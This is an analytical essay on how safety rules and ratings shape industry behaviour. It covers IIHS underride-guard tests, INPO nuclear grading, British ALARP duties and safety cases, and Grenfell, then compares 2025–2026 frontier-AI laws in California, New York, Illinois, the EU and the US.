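A US standard that took effect in 1998 required trailer guards strong enough for a crash at 30 mph. Since 2007 Canada has required them to withstand a crash at 35 mph, which involves 36 percent more energy. In 2010 and 2011 IIHS crashed a midsize car into trailers from three manufacturers. A Hyundai guard that met the US standard but not the Canadian one broke at 35 mph even when the car hit it squarely. IIHS petitioned NHTSA for a stronger rule.

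By 2013 the eight largest manufacturers all had guards that met the Canadian standard. IIHS's *New crash tests* (2013) cites that standard as one likely reason they so far exceeded the American one. The manufacturers were largely complying with another country's minimum, which would have looked like impressive over-compliance to someone who considered only US law.

Most trailer manufacturers had gone little further than the legal minimum for rear guards. IIHS tested eight trailers in three crashes at 35 mph. The car hit the guard with its full width in the first crash, half its width in the second, and 30 percent of its width, at the trailer's outer corner, in the third. Neither the United States nor Canada required a guard to pass the third test, and only one manufacturer's guard did.

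| Manufacturers, out of eight, with a guard that passed | 2013 | March 2017 | September 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full width | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half width | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 percent | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The exception in 2013 was Manac, a Canadian company. On most trailers the guard's vertical supports were about 28 inches from the trailer's edge, so a car that hit the corner bent the unsupported end forward. Manac's supports were 18 inches from the edge.

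In 2017 IIHS introduced the Toughguard award for guards that passed all three tests. The first recipients were Manac and four companies that had already reworked their designs and asked for new tests: Great Dane, Stoughton, Vanguard and Wabash (IIHS, 2017). The other three companies received the award by September 2018. Together, the eight made about 80 percent of the trailers on American roads (IIHS, 2018).

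However, some of these manufacturers sold the stronger guard only as an option. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Impact Guards, Rear Impact Protection* (2022), NHTSA estimated that 28 percent of the new trailers that needed a guard had one that could pass the 30 percent test. It also estimated that requiring a stronger guard on the rest would cost about $1,000 to $1,600 per trailer over the trailer's life, mostly for fuel to haul the extra weight. The haulage company pays for the guard, but the people it protects are in other people's cars. A family that buys a car with a good crash rating is protecting itself, which may be why the car ratings spread through nearly all new vehicles and the trailer award did not.

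### The rig and the trailer

Guard manufacturers may test a guard by bolting it to a rigid frame instead of a trailer. While developing the award, IIHS found that many guards that survived on this rig broke off in tests on the trailers they were made for, because the bolts or the trailer gave way (IIHS, 2025). Vanguard's guard was certified to the Canadian standard in 2013, but its bolts sheared when half of a car's width hit it.

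NHTSA kept the rig. It said that guards in its own tests had performed similarly on the rig and on trailers, and that small manufacturers might have to wreck a substantial part of their output if they tested on real trailers. But it added a requirement that every connection carrying force from the guard to its mounting survive the test. The rig could hide a weakness in a trailer, but there is no sign that manufacturers deliberately built weak trailers to take advantage of this.

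The 2022 rule on truck underride protection raised the US standard to roughly the Canadian level, which 94 percent of new trailers already met. NHTSA expected the rule to save about one life every two years. IIHS criticized it in *New federal rule on truck underride protection does not go far enough* (2022), saying the IIHS award had already led the largest manufacturers to go well beyond the new standard.

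NHTSA had considered adding the 30 percent test. It estimated that the test would save 0.75 to 1.5 lives a year at a cost of at least $69 million per life, compared with the $11.6 million at which the government valued a life saved. It also worried that moving the supports outward might weaken the middle of the guard, where more crashes happen. In the full-width test, the car had slid 1,350 millimetres under the Manac trailer and 990 under the Wabash. The agency added that its standards "act as a floor, not a ceiling", so manufacturers were free to sell the stronger guards.

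IIHS disputed the crash data behind these estimates, partly because researchers had gathered some of it by telephone a year or two after the crashes. NHTSA replied that IIHS's own sample of 30 crashes was too small to generalise from. Whoever is right, a weakness of ratings is that IIHS can ask for more safety without showing that it is worth the money, whereas NHTSA has to weigh the cost of a standard before imposing it.

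### Why the ratings could move so fast

IIHS petitioned for stronger guards in 2011. NHTSA proposed a rule in December 2015 and issued it in 2022, and manufacturers had to comply from July 2024. By contrast, IIHS published its passenger-side results in June 2016 and was rating vehicles on that side 16 months later. Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award* explains that IIHS can adjust its criteria more easily because NHTSA must follow a lengthy process and allow industry to comment. (A law that Congress passed in 2021 requires NHTSA to re-examine the rear-guard standards within five years of issuing the new rule.)

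The ratings' effect also depends on buyers seeing them. Surveys of car dealers suggest that a good safety rating can raise a model's sales (WardsAuto, 2026), so a manufacturer can recover the cost of earning a better rating, as it can for a new drug in Germany.

It also matters that the insurers who fund IIHS pay for crashes and don't sell cars. But its ratings are no longer fully independent of manufacturers, because IIHS now lets them submit video and data from their own tests for some ratings, including the passenger-side rating and the Toughguard award. IIHS staff review the material, and when IIHS launched the passenger-side rating, it said it would run occasional audit tests.

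### Back seats and faster crashes

IIHS recently found a gap in back-seat protection like the one on the passenger's side. For years virtually every vehicle had a good rating in the 40 percent overlap test, which used a dummy only in the driver's seat. When IIHS added a back-seat dummy in 2022, many vehicles did badly. Far fewer models won awards in early 2025, when both awards began to require solid back-seat protection, according to IIHS's *News releases*.

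The 2026 awards require a good rating in the revised test, whereas an acceptable rating used to be enough for the lower award. Even so, IIHS (2026) reported that 63 vehicles had qualified by March, up from 48 at the same point in 2025. The redesigned Nissan Kicks first earned a poor rating, but Nissan quickly changed the rear seat belts, and vehicles built after June 2026 are rated good, according to an October release from IIHS (2026). The Audi Q3 and Chevrolet Trailblazer still had good ratings in the small overlap test but poor ones in the revised test.

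Carmakers might hold back if a tester keeps raising its requirements, as in the ratchet effect. The newest crash-avoidance test, which checks whether a car brakes in time for another car, a motorcycle or a trailer at up to 43 mph, shows little sign of this. More than 70 percent of the 2025 models that IIHS evaluated were rated good or acceptable, even though the test didn't yet count towards an award. Competition among carmakers may weaken the effect here.

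## Accident inquiries and the move to goal-based safety duties

Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare death rates in better and worse designs. Nuclear reactors and oil platforms have too few major accidents for that, so much of the evidence on their safety rules comes from official inquiries. Some inquiries have blamed a habit of assuming that complying with the rules was enough to ensure safety. Industries and governments have responded by grading plants against standards above the legal minimum, or by relying less on detailed rules and more on a general duty to reduce risk.

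### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted. President Carter appointed an inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October.

The commissioners found that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people hadn't made mistakes. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on making plants survive the worst possible equipment failures, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe. A large break develops so fast that machines must respond automatically. The industry had given far less attention to combinations of small failures, which are much more common and may develop slowly enough for the outcome to depend on the operators.

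The commissioners wrote that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." They thought the rules had become so long and complex that the effort of complying with them could itself harm safety. The problem they described is closer to designing to the test, because plants were well prepared for the accidents that the rules emphasised but badly prepared for others. It isn't evidence of levelling down, since the commissioners didn't report that good plants had cut back to the legal minimum.

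A company can make the same mistake with its own measure. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the official US report on BP's 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how BP did so before the spill. In 2009, BP reported that its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 percent in a decade. During that decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Investigators found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety (avoiding slips and sprains) but neglected the maintenance and hazard analysis that prevent explosions.

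### The missing comparison

An inquiry can question staff, read internal documents and reconstruct what people knew at each moment, which no statistical study can do. But an inquiry takes place after a failure. Suppose managers at 80 of 100 plants equate compliance with safety, and this attitude has no effect on the risk of an accident. Inquiries would still find the attitude after about 80 percent of accidents, and could easily blame it.

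To learn whether the attitude matters, investigators would also need to visit plants that worked under the same rules and had no accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island closely studied one utility, its main suppliers and the regulator, and acknowledged that it had not examined the whole industry. Its account of the accident's causes is strong evidence about that plant, but its claim about how regulation affects nuclear safety in general is an informed judgement.

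### Plants that grade each other

The commissioners recommended strict government standards, but added that meeting them would not guarantee safety. They also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island). In December 1979 the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, kept its power to license plants and shut them down.

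According to *Changing Business as Usual*, an INPO team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where they watched staff at work and in simulated emergencies. INPO told them not to work from a checklist.

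INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1 to 5, with 1 the best. Around 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private room, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" (Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*).

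The grades also affected insurance premiums. The owners insured their plants against on-site damage and lost production through a mutual company. Its staff could look at the grades in INPO's office at least once a year, but not copy them, and the company charged plants with top grades less. INPO grades, like crash ratings, therefore rewarded companies for exceeding the legal minimum.

Unlike crash ratings, the grades were secret. INPO had at first circulated its inspection reports across the industry to shame poor performers, but chief executives were nervous about the risks, and inspectors wrote so tactfully that the reports lost much of their force. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. According to Taylor and Wolak, INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 that this change had led to more open discussion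 of problems.

Peer pressure worked partly because the companies depended on each other. After Three Mile Island, they thought another accident anywhere could close every plant. The head of Detroit Edison told them, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." A carmaker doesn't face this risk, since a rival's unsafe car may help its sales.

INPO could put enough pressure on a plant's owner to force out top executives. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where staff had been found asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC shut the plant down, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

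### Whether the grades made plants safer

American plants have run much better since INPO began. Taylor and Wolak report that reactors produced less than half their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown also fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

These figures don't isolate INPO's effect. The index counts output as well as safety, and a company has other reasons to keep a plant running. Shutdown risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Pressure on the worst performers should produce that pattern, but plants that had just been unlucky would have improved too. The United States has had no major reactor accident since 1979, but one accident is too few to establish an earlier rate for comparison.

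The NRC also revised its oversight over the same years, and state regulators began to pay owners more for reliable output. Companies with many plants took over from companies with one or two, so the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012. About half of all reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors, before and after their sale, with reactors that weren't sold, and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO covered both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

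That finding is also somewhat reassuring about a worry that Taylor and Wolak raise. An independent owner might keep running a reactor that it ought to shut down, because the reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run and the electricity may sell for $3,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. But INPO's grades did separate good plants from merely acceptable ones. The NRC's scale also has five categories, and for 2025 the NRC placed five of 95 reactors in the second (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). If nearly all the others were in the first, most owners have no higher category to aim for.

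### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain instead adopted goal-based duties, which state the outcome a firm must achieve and leave the means to the firm. Since 1974 British law has required employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety professionals call the resulting level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator, says in *ALARP "at a glance"* that this wording lets it set goals instead of prescribing what firms must do.

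The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner's death, which HSE quotes. An employer puts the risk on one side of a scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. It may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. A measure that costs slightly more than it is worth is therefore still compulsory. HSE's draft formula, reproduced in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), is that a firm may reject a measure if

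costs / benefits > DF

where DF, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1 and depends on things like the size of the risk.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill ten workers. A £150,000 shutdown valve would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000. Over 25 years the valve would prevent an average of 0.02 deaths. If a life saved is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000, so the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With a disproportion factor of 5, the firm has to buy the valve because it costs less than £200,000, five times the benefit.

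| | Explosion would kill ten | Explosion would kill one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average deaths prevented over 25 years | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Value of the benefit | £40,000 | £4,000 |
| Most the firm must spend, with a factor of 5 | £200,000 | £20,000 |
| Must it buy the £150,000 valve? | Yes | No |

The same valve is compulsory at one plant and optional at the other. If its price fell to £15,000, the second plant would have to buy it too, without any change in the law. The same fall in price would make a fixed minimum standard out of date.

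In principle, then, the duty has no single level for an industry to bunch at. Each firm's stopping point depends on its costs. In the simple model, suppose each unit of safety is worth 2 to society and the disproportion factor is 3. A firm with costs of e²/2 must improve until the next unit costs 6, at a safety level of 6. A firm with twice those costs may stop at 3. A firm that wants to do less therefore has a reason to exaggerate its costs, and the regulator needs enough expertise to notice.

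In practice, the duty also has some fixed points. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A firm could aim for the lower figure and expect few questions. Firms must also follow recognised good practice before considering further measures, and many probably stop there.

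Good practice can rise over time. A safety measure that a firm adds because it is reasonably practicable may later enter an industry standard and become the starting point for the next project. Risktec's *Prescriptive safety*, an article by a safety consultancy, warns that standards can't rise forever at an affordable cost. A firm that expects its improvements to become compulsory also has a reason to make fewer of them, as in the ratchet effect.

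Reducing one risk can increase another. After an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974, the company switched to a safer process, but the new process used a raw material that another site made by an equally hazardous process. Kletz (2004), in *Looking Beyond ALARP*, gives this as an example of firms applying a duty too narrowly.

The British government now plans to weaken the test in the nuclear industry. A review led by the economist John Fingleton recommended in November 2025 that the legal test should be whether a measure is proportionate, not whether its cost is grossly disproportionate. The reviewers had earlier complained that people's interpretation of the duty fostered "a culture of risk aversion" (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025)). A judge has also called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, as Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach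 to health & safety risk* explains. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. If "proportionate" came to mean a factor close to 1, neither plant in the example would have to buy the £150,000 valve.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

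A general duty is hard to enforce before an accident, because the regulator has no list of requirements to check. In July 1988 explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The judge who led the inquiry, Lord Cullen, recommended that every offshore operator should have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its installation is safe enough. Britain made this compulsory in 1992. (Some AI developers have since borrowed the idea.)

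The operator identifies what could go wrong on its platform, describes the barriers that would prevent or contain each accident, and assigns people to maintain them. It submits this safety case before work begins and revises it periodically. HSE's engineers examine the case, suggest improvements, and later visit the platform to check that the operator is doing what it promised. The operator must show that its plan is adequate, whereas under a detailed rulebook an inspector must find a breach.

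The arrangement requires a lot of expertise from the regulator. HSE and its Norwegian counterpart replaced checklist inspectors with engineers who could judge a plan, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies. The public can't read the safety cases, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the engineers are strict enough.

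A goal-based duty also requires firms to think for themselves. Le Coze and Journé report in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* that most French companies with hazardous plants pay consultants to write their safety cases. Inspectors can require a second expert to review the safety case, but the company chooses and pays that expert too. A safety case written by consultants may satisfy the regulator without changing how anyone at the plant works.

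Safety cases have not prevented every failure. In 2003 a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea and flooded it with methane, which by luck did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode, and paid a fine of about $290,000. In the same year, two men died in a gas leak on Shell's Brent Bravo platform. Like the accidents that led to safety cases, these are weak evidence because they don't show how many accidents the rules in force at the time prevented.

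### Evidence on results

The Transportation Research Board committee found little good evidence that flexible rules reduce major accidents. Norway's offshore regulator uses an index of gas leaks, fires and other warning signs to estimate the likelihood of a major accident, and the estimate halved in about a decade. Major accidents are too rare to confirm the fall, and the regulator can't show that its rules caused it. Insurance claims for damage at large American chemical plants fell by 40 percent in roughly the decade after a rule required the plants to have safety management systems, but this before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

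The only study the committee knew of that could support a causal claim concerned pollution. Lori Bennear compared more than 30,000 American factories in states with and without a requirement that firms write pollution-prevention plans. Factories in states with the requirement reduced toxic emissions by about 30 percent more than the others, after she allowed for other differences. The effect was no longer statistically significant after six years. Writing the first plan may make managers notice cheap improvements, and once they have made those, the plan can become paperwork. Offshore workers call records that bear little relation to practice "pencil-whipping".

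The committee also objected to calling these rules performance-based. A rule that requires a management system doesn't require the system to succeed, so a firm can comply and still be dangerous. The requirement to have a risk plan was flexible, but it applied only above a fixed quantity of hazardous chemicals. To stay below it, some small firms stored chemicals off site, sometimes in unsafe conditions.

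Whether such a rule suits an industry depends on several conditions, according to the committee.

| | Detailed rules suit | Flexible management duties suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the risk | Well understood, with a proven remedy | Complex, and different at each site |
| Technology | Similar across firms | Varied or changing quickly |
| Firms | Small, with few engineers | Large, and able to analyse their own risks |
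| Regulator | Few specialists | Enough experts to judge a firm's plan |

Pipelines show why regulators usually combine the two approaches. Almost everywhere, a low-voltage current prevents steel pipes from corroding, so American and Canadian regulators require one. The risk that someone will dig into a pipe depends on what is nearby, so American operators must also write their own plans for preventing such damage. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the Transportation Research Board's study, gives both examples.

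A shortage of experts can turn a flexible rule back into a checklist. The US pipeline regulator relies on state inspectors to check local gas companies' safety plans, and gives the inspectors an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly answered yes or no. Its own inspectors use a 132-page manual for large long-distance pipelines. A small gas company can easily learn which boxes the state inspector will tick, and many such companies told regulators they would prefer detailed rules anyway.

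Severe penalties can also backfire. A firm may write a less ambitious safety plan if a regulator punishes it for missing the plan's goals, or if it fears that someone will use the plan against it in court after an accident.

### English buildings before Grenfell

Buildings are a difficult case for goal-based duties because thousands of firms of very different sizes work on them. The Transportation Research Board notes that New Zealand adopted flexible building standards, and enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that officials struggled to hold builders to them.

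England had also replaced most of its detailed building rules with goals in 1985. Outside walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The government published guidance, Approved Document B, on how builders could usually meet this goal. Following the guidance did not guarantee that a building complied with the law, and builders could meet the goal in another way.

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the building through newly fitted cladding panels with a plastic core between thin sheets of aluminium. The public inquiry found that the walls did not comply with the goal-based rule because they had helped the fire to spread.

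The guidance had recommended a rating called Class 0 for the surface of cladding on tall buildings. The tests for it were small-scale and mainly measured how a product's surface behaved in a fire, so a panel with an aluminium face could earn the rating despite its plastic core. According to the inquiry's final report in 2024, similar panels had burned violently in a large test in 2001, but the government neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry also found that some manufacturers had misled their customers. One had added fire-resistant boards to a test of its insulation and left them out of its description of the test.

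Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, reviewed the system for the government in 2018. She described a "race to the bottom", in which firms misunderstood the rules or exploited their ambiguity to build as quickly and cheaply as possible. The inquiry later recommended that the guidance carry a clear warning that following it might not be enough to comply with the law.

Many firms had in effect turned the guidance into a minimum standard and aimed for that. A designer could check a Class 0 certificate in minutes, while showing that a whole wall would resist fire required expertise that many firms and inspectors lacked. The government later found similar cladding on hundreds of other tall buildings, so the evidence goes beyond one accident. But it doesn't prove that detailed rules are worse than goal-based duties. A simple ban on combustible cladding would have ruled out the panels at Grenfell.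 The government introduced such a ban for new tall blocks of flats in December 2018, although Hackitt had not recommended it.

### Approval before building

Hackitt wanted to keep the goals but make developers prove they had met them. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a new regulator, at first within HSE, for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers of these buildings must pass three approval stages, called gateways. At these gateways, they must address fire safety in their planning application, show that the detailed design meets the building regulations before work starts, and show that the finished building meets them before anyone moves in. Those responsible for an occupied tower must also write a safety case for it.

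The regulator was supposed to decide on a new building at the second gateway within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many developers waited far longer. The regulator said many applications didn't show how the design would comply, while developers complained that it hadn't explained what a good application looked like. In the summer of 2025 the government appointed new leaders for the regulator, which brought more specialists in-house and set up a separate team for new buildings. In January 2026 the regulator left HSE and became its own body.

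Given the National Academies committee's conditions, we would expect both complaints. Judging whether a building meets a goal takes more skill than checking whether it follows a rule, and the regulator had too few people with that skill. Few buildings have passed through all three gateways, so there is no evidence yet on whether they are safer. Industry bodies have published guidance on what to put in an application. This should shorten the wait, but developers could treat the new guidance as they treated the old, and submit whatever it lists without asking whether the building would resist a fire.

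## AI safety rules in force and how developers have responded

By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed safety laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The US government had added a voluntary framework for examining such models before release. The published rules mostly require a developer to write down how it manages risk and then follow that plan. None works like California's minimum of 3.5 hours of nursing care.

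Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws, which share most of their wording. Who is covered under each law depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Level of safety set by law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the European Commission designates | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | None in numbers; the Commission can challenge the developer's judgement |
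| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each model; report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | None |
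| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Organisations that audit or assess AI | Meet state criteria; join a register | None |
| US voluntary framework, from an order of June 2026 | Not public | Give the government early access to models | Not public |

### A bar that each developer writes

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They include how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, and protects the model from theft. The law counts an incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier draft of the bill "does not prescribe any particular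 standards", and the final version doesn't either.

Suppose two developers test how much their models help novices with a laboratory exercise that resembles making a biological weapon. Developer A's framework forbids release if the model raises the novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, while Developer B's allows an increase of up to 40 points. If each developer's finished model raises the rate by 25 points, A has to hold its model back or add safeguards and B can release its model, yet both have complied with SB 53.

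If A releases its model anyway, it breaks its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. A could avoid this by first raising its limit from 10 points to 40. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission.

In practice, each developer is held to the safety framework it writes for itself, so a strict framework carries more legal risk than a loose one. The National Academies committee warned of the same problem with safety plans in other hazardous industries. The $1 million fine is probably too small to matter much, since it is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it. A developer caught breaking a public promise would also have to explain itself to customers and investors.

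California's politicians had stricter options than SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some releases and required audits, but the governor vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters dropped the audits to answer opponents, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

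AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the choice, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks must be as one of the choices California faces in putting the law into practice. The level of detail affects whether outsiders can compare developers' limits. If two developers must both publish their limits as numbers, anyone can see which is looser, but not if one of them may simply write that it "considers" its test results.

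The law provides for periodic review, but only of who it covers, not of how safe a model should be. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

SB 53 also required little that was new from the leading developers. In the law's opening findings, the legislature says that the major developers already had published frameworks and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the EU's AI Act likewise copied a system companies had built for themselves. The leading developers could therefore weaken their practices somewhat and still comply with SB 53.

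### Audits of compliance

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law, and the two now require identical frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A developer no longer has to publish its safety plan before releasing a model (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, a difference from California's law that could become important.

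The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

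This should catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but not one whose framework is weak. In the example, an auditor would report developer A for releasing its model and find nothing wrong at developer B, although the two models are equally dangerous.

SB 813 could eventually fill some of that gap. It requires a Californian agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for organisations that assess the risks of AI models, which is a broader task than checking compliance. Under the bill's text, developers do not have to hire these organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405, signed on the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

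SB 813 avoids one of the mistakes identified in the liability model. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer that passed the audit can still lose, so it still has a reason to do more than the auditor asked.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, welcomes independent checks but asks what the inspectors are "inspecting against". Accountants have a written standard for how a company must report a debt or a sale, while auditors of frontier models have the developer's own document. He wants a standards board that is independent of both the companies and the White House.

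### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is closer to a goal-based duty. Since August 2025 it has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model falls into this group automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

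A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the safety chapter, a developer defines measurable tiers of risk, decides in advance which are acceptable, and leaves a margin for error. If a model falls outside the acceptable tiers, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. No American state law contains this requirement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

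The developer still proposes the tiers. Developers A and B could both write frameworks that follow the code's structure, with limits of 10 and 40 points respectively. Unlike in California, the Commission's AI Office can object that 40 is too high. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose them. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million.

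How strict this is will depend on the people who read the frameworks, as with British safety cases. An understaffed AI Office might check only that each section of the code has a matching section in the framework. The office would need experts in biology and computer security to argue with a developer about whether 40 points is acceptable.

### The American framework nobody can read

The US order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order created no mandatory licence, and that the president could hardly have done so without a law from Congress or some existing power. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing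 System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

Two cases in June explain why. The government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model (Brennan Center, 2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Then, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-vetted users. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the norm (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

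These decisions had much more force than a $1 million fine, because each kept a finished product from most of its customers. But outsiders don't know what either model would have had to do to pass. Conner notes that even the list of covered models is unknown.

A secret standard keeps developers from stopping exactly at the minimum, because they don't know where it is. A cautious developer might leave a wide margin, as a sewage works does when its results are unpredictable. That would make the public safer only if the government's decisions depend on safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the action against Anthropic had more to do with a long dispute over military use of its models than with safety. If developers believe that, they will put their effort into good relations with officials, as Castro predicted they would under government approval.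 Two cases are too few to show whether this is happening.

Keeping the review rules secret may also favour the largest companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* says that only incumbents have read the rules. Those companies could aim for the minimum while smaller rivals had to guess what it was.

### Staying below the thresholds

Developers can also respond to a size threshold by staying under it. A company planning to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could avoid SB 53 by using about 9 percent less computing power. Frontier companies have little reason to do this, because they would give up some of the capability they sell to avoid paperwork they were mostly doing already. A company slightly behind them that has no safety team would gain more.

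If developers were avoiding the threshold, models would bunch just below 10²⁶. This would be harder to spot than in Houde's refrigerator data, because SB 53's transparency report covers a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not the computing power used to train it. Outsiders have to estimate that figure, and estimates that could be off by a factor of two would blur any cluster.

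Developers may train a model with less computing power for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to OpenAI getting better returns from the later stages of training.

Developers may also reach the level of capability the threshold is meant to capture without using enough computing operations to cross it. SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and later fine-tuning. It doesn't mention those a model uses while answering, or those a large model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, though both can make a model more capable. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes how hard it is to draw the line, since a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and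 a narrow one presumably misses some dangerous ones.

The $500 million revenue threshold is harder to dodge, because few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a framework.

### Changes to the developers' own frameworks

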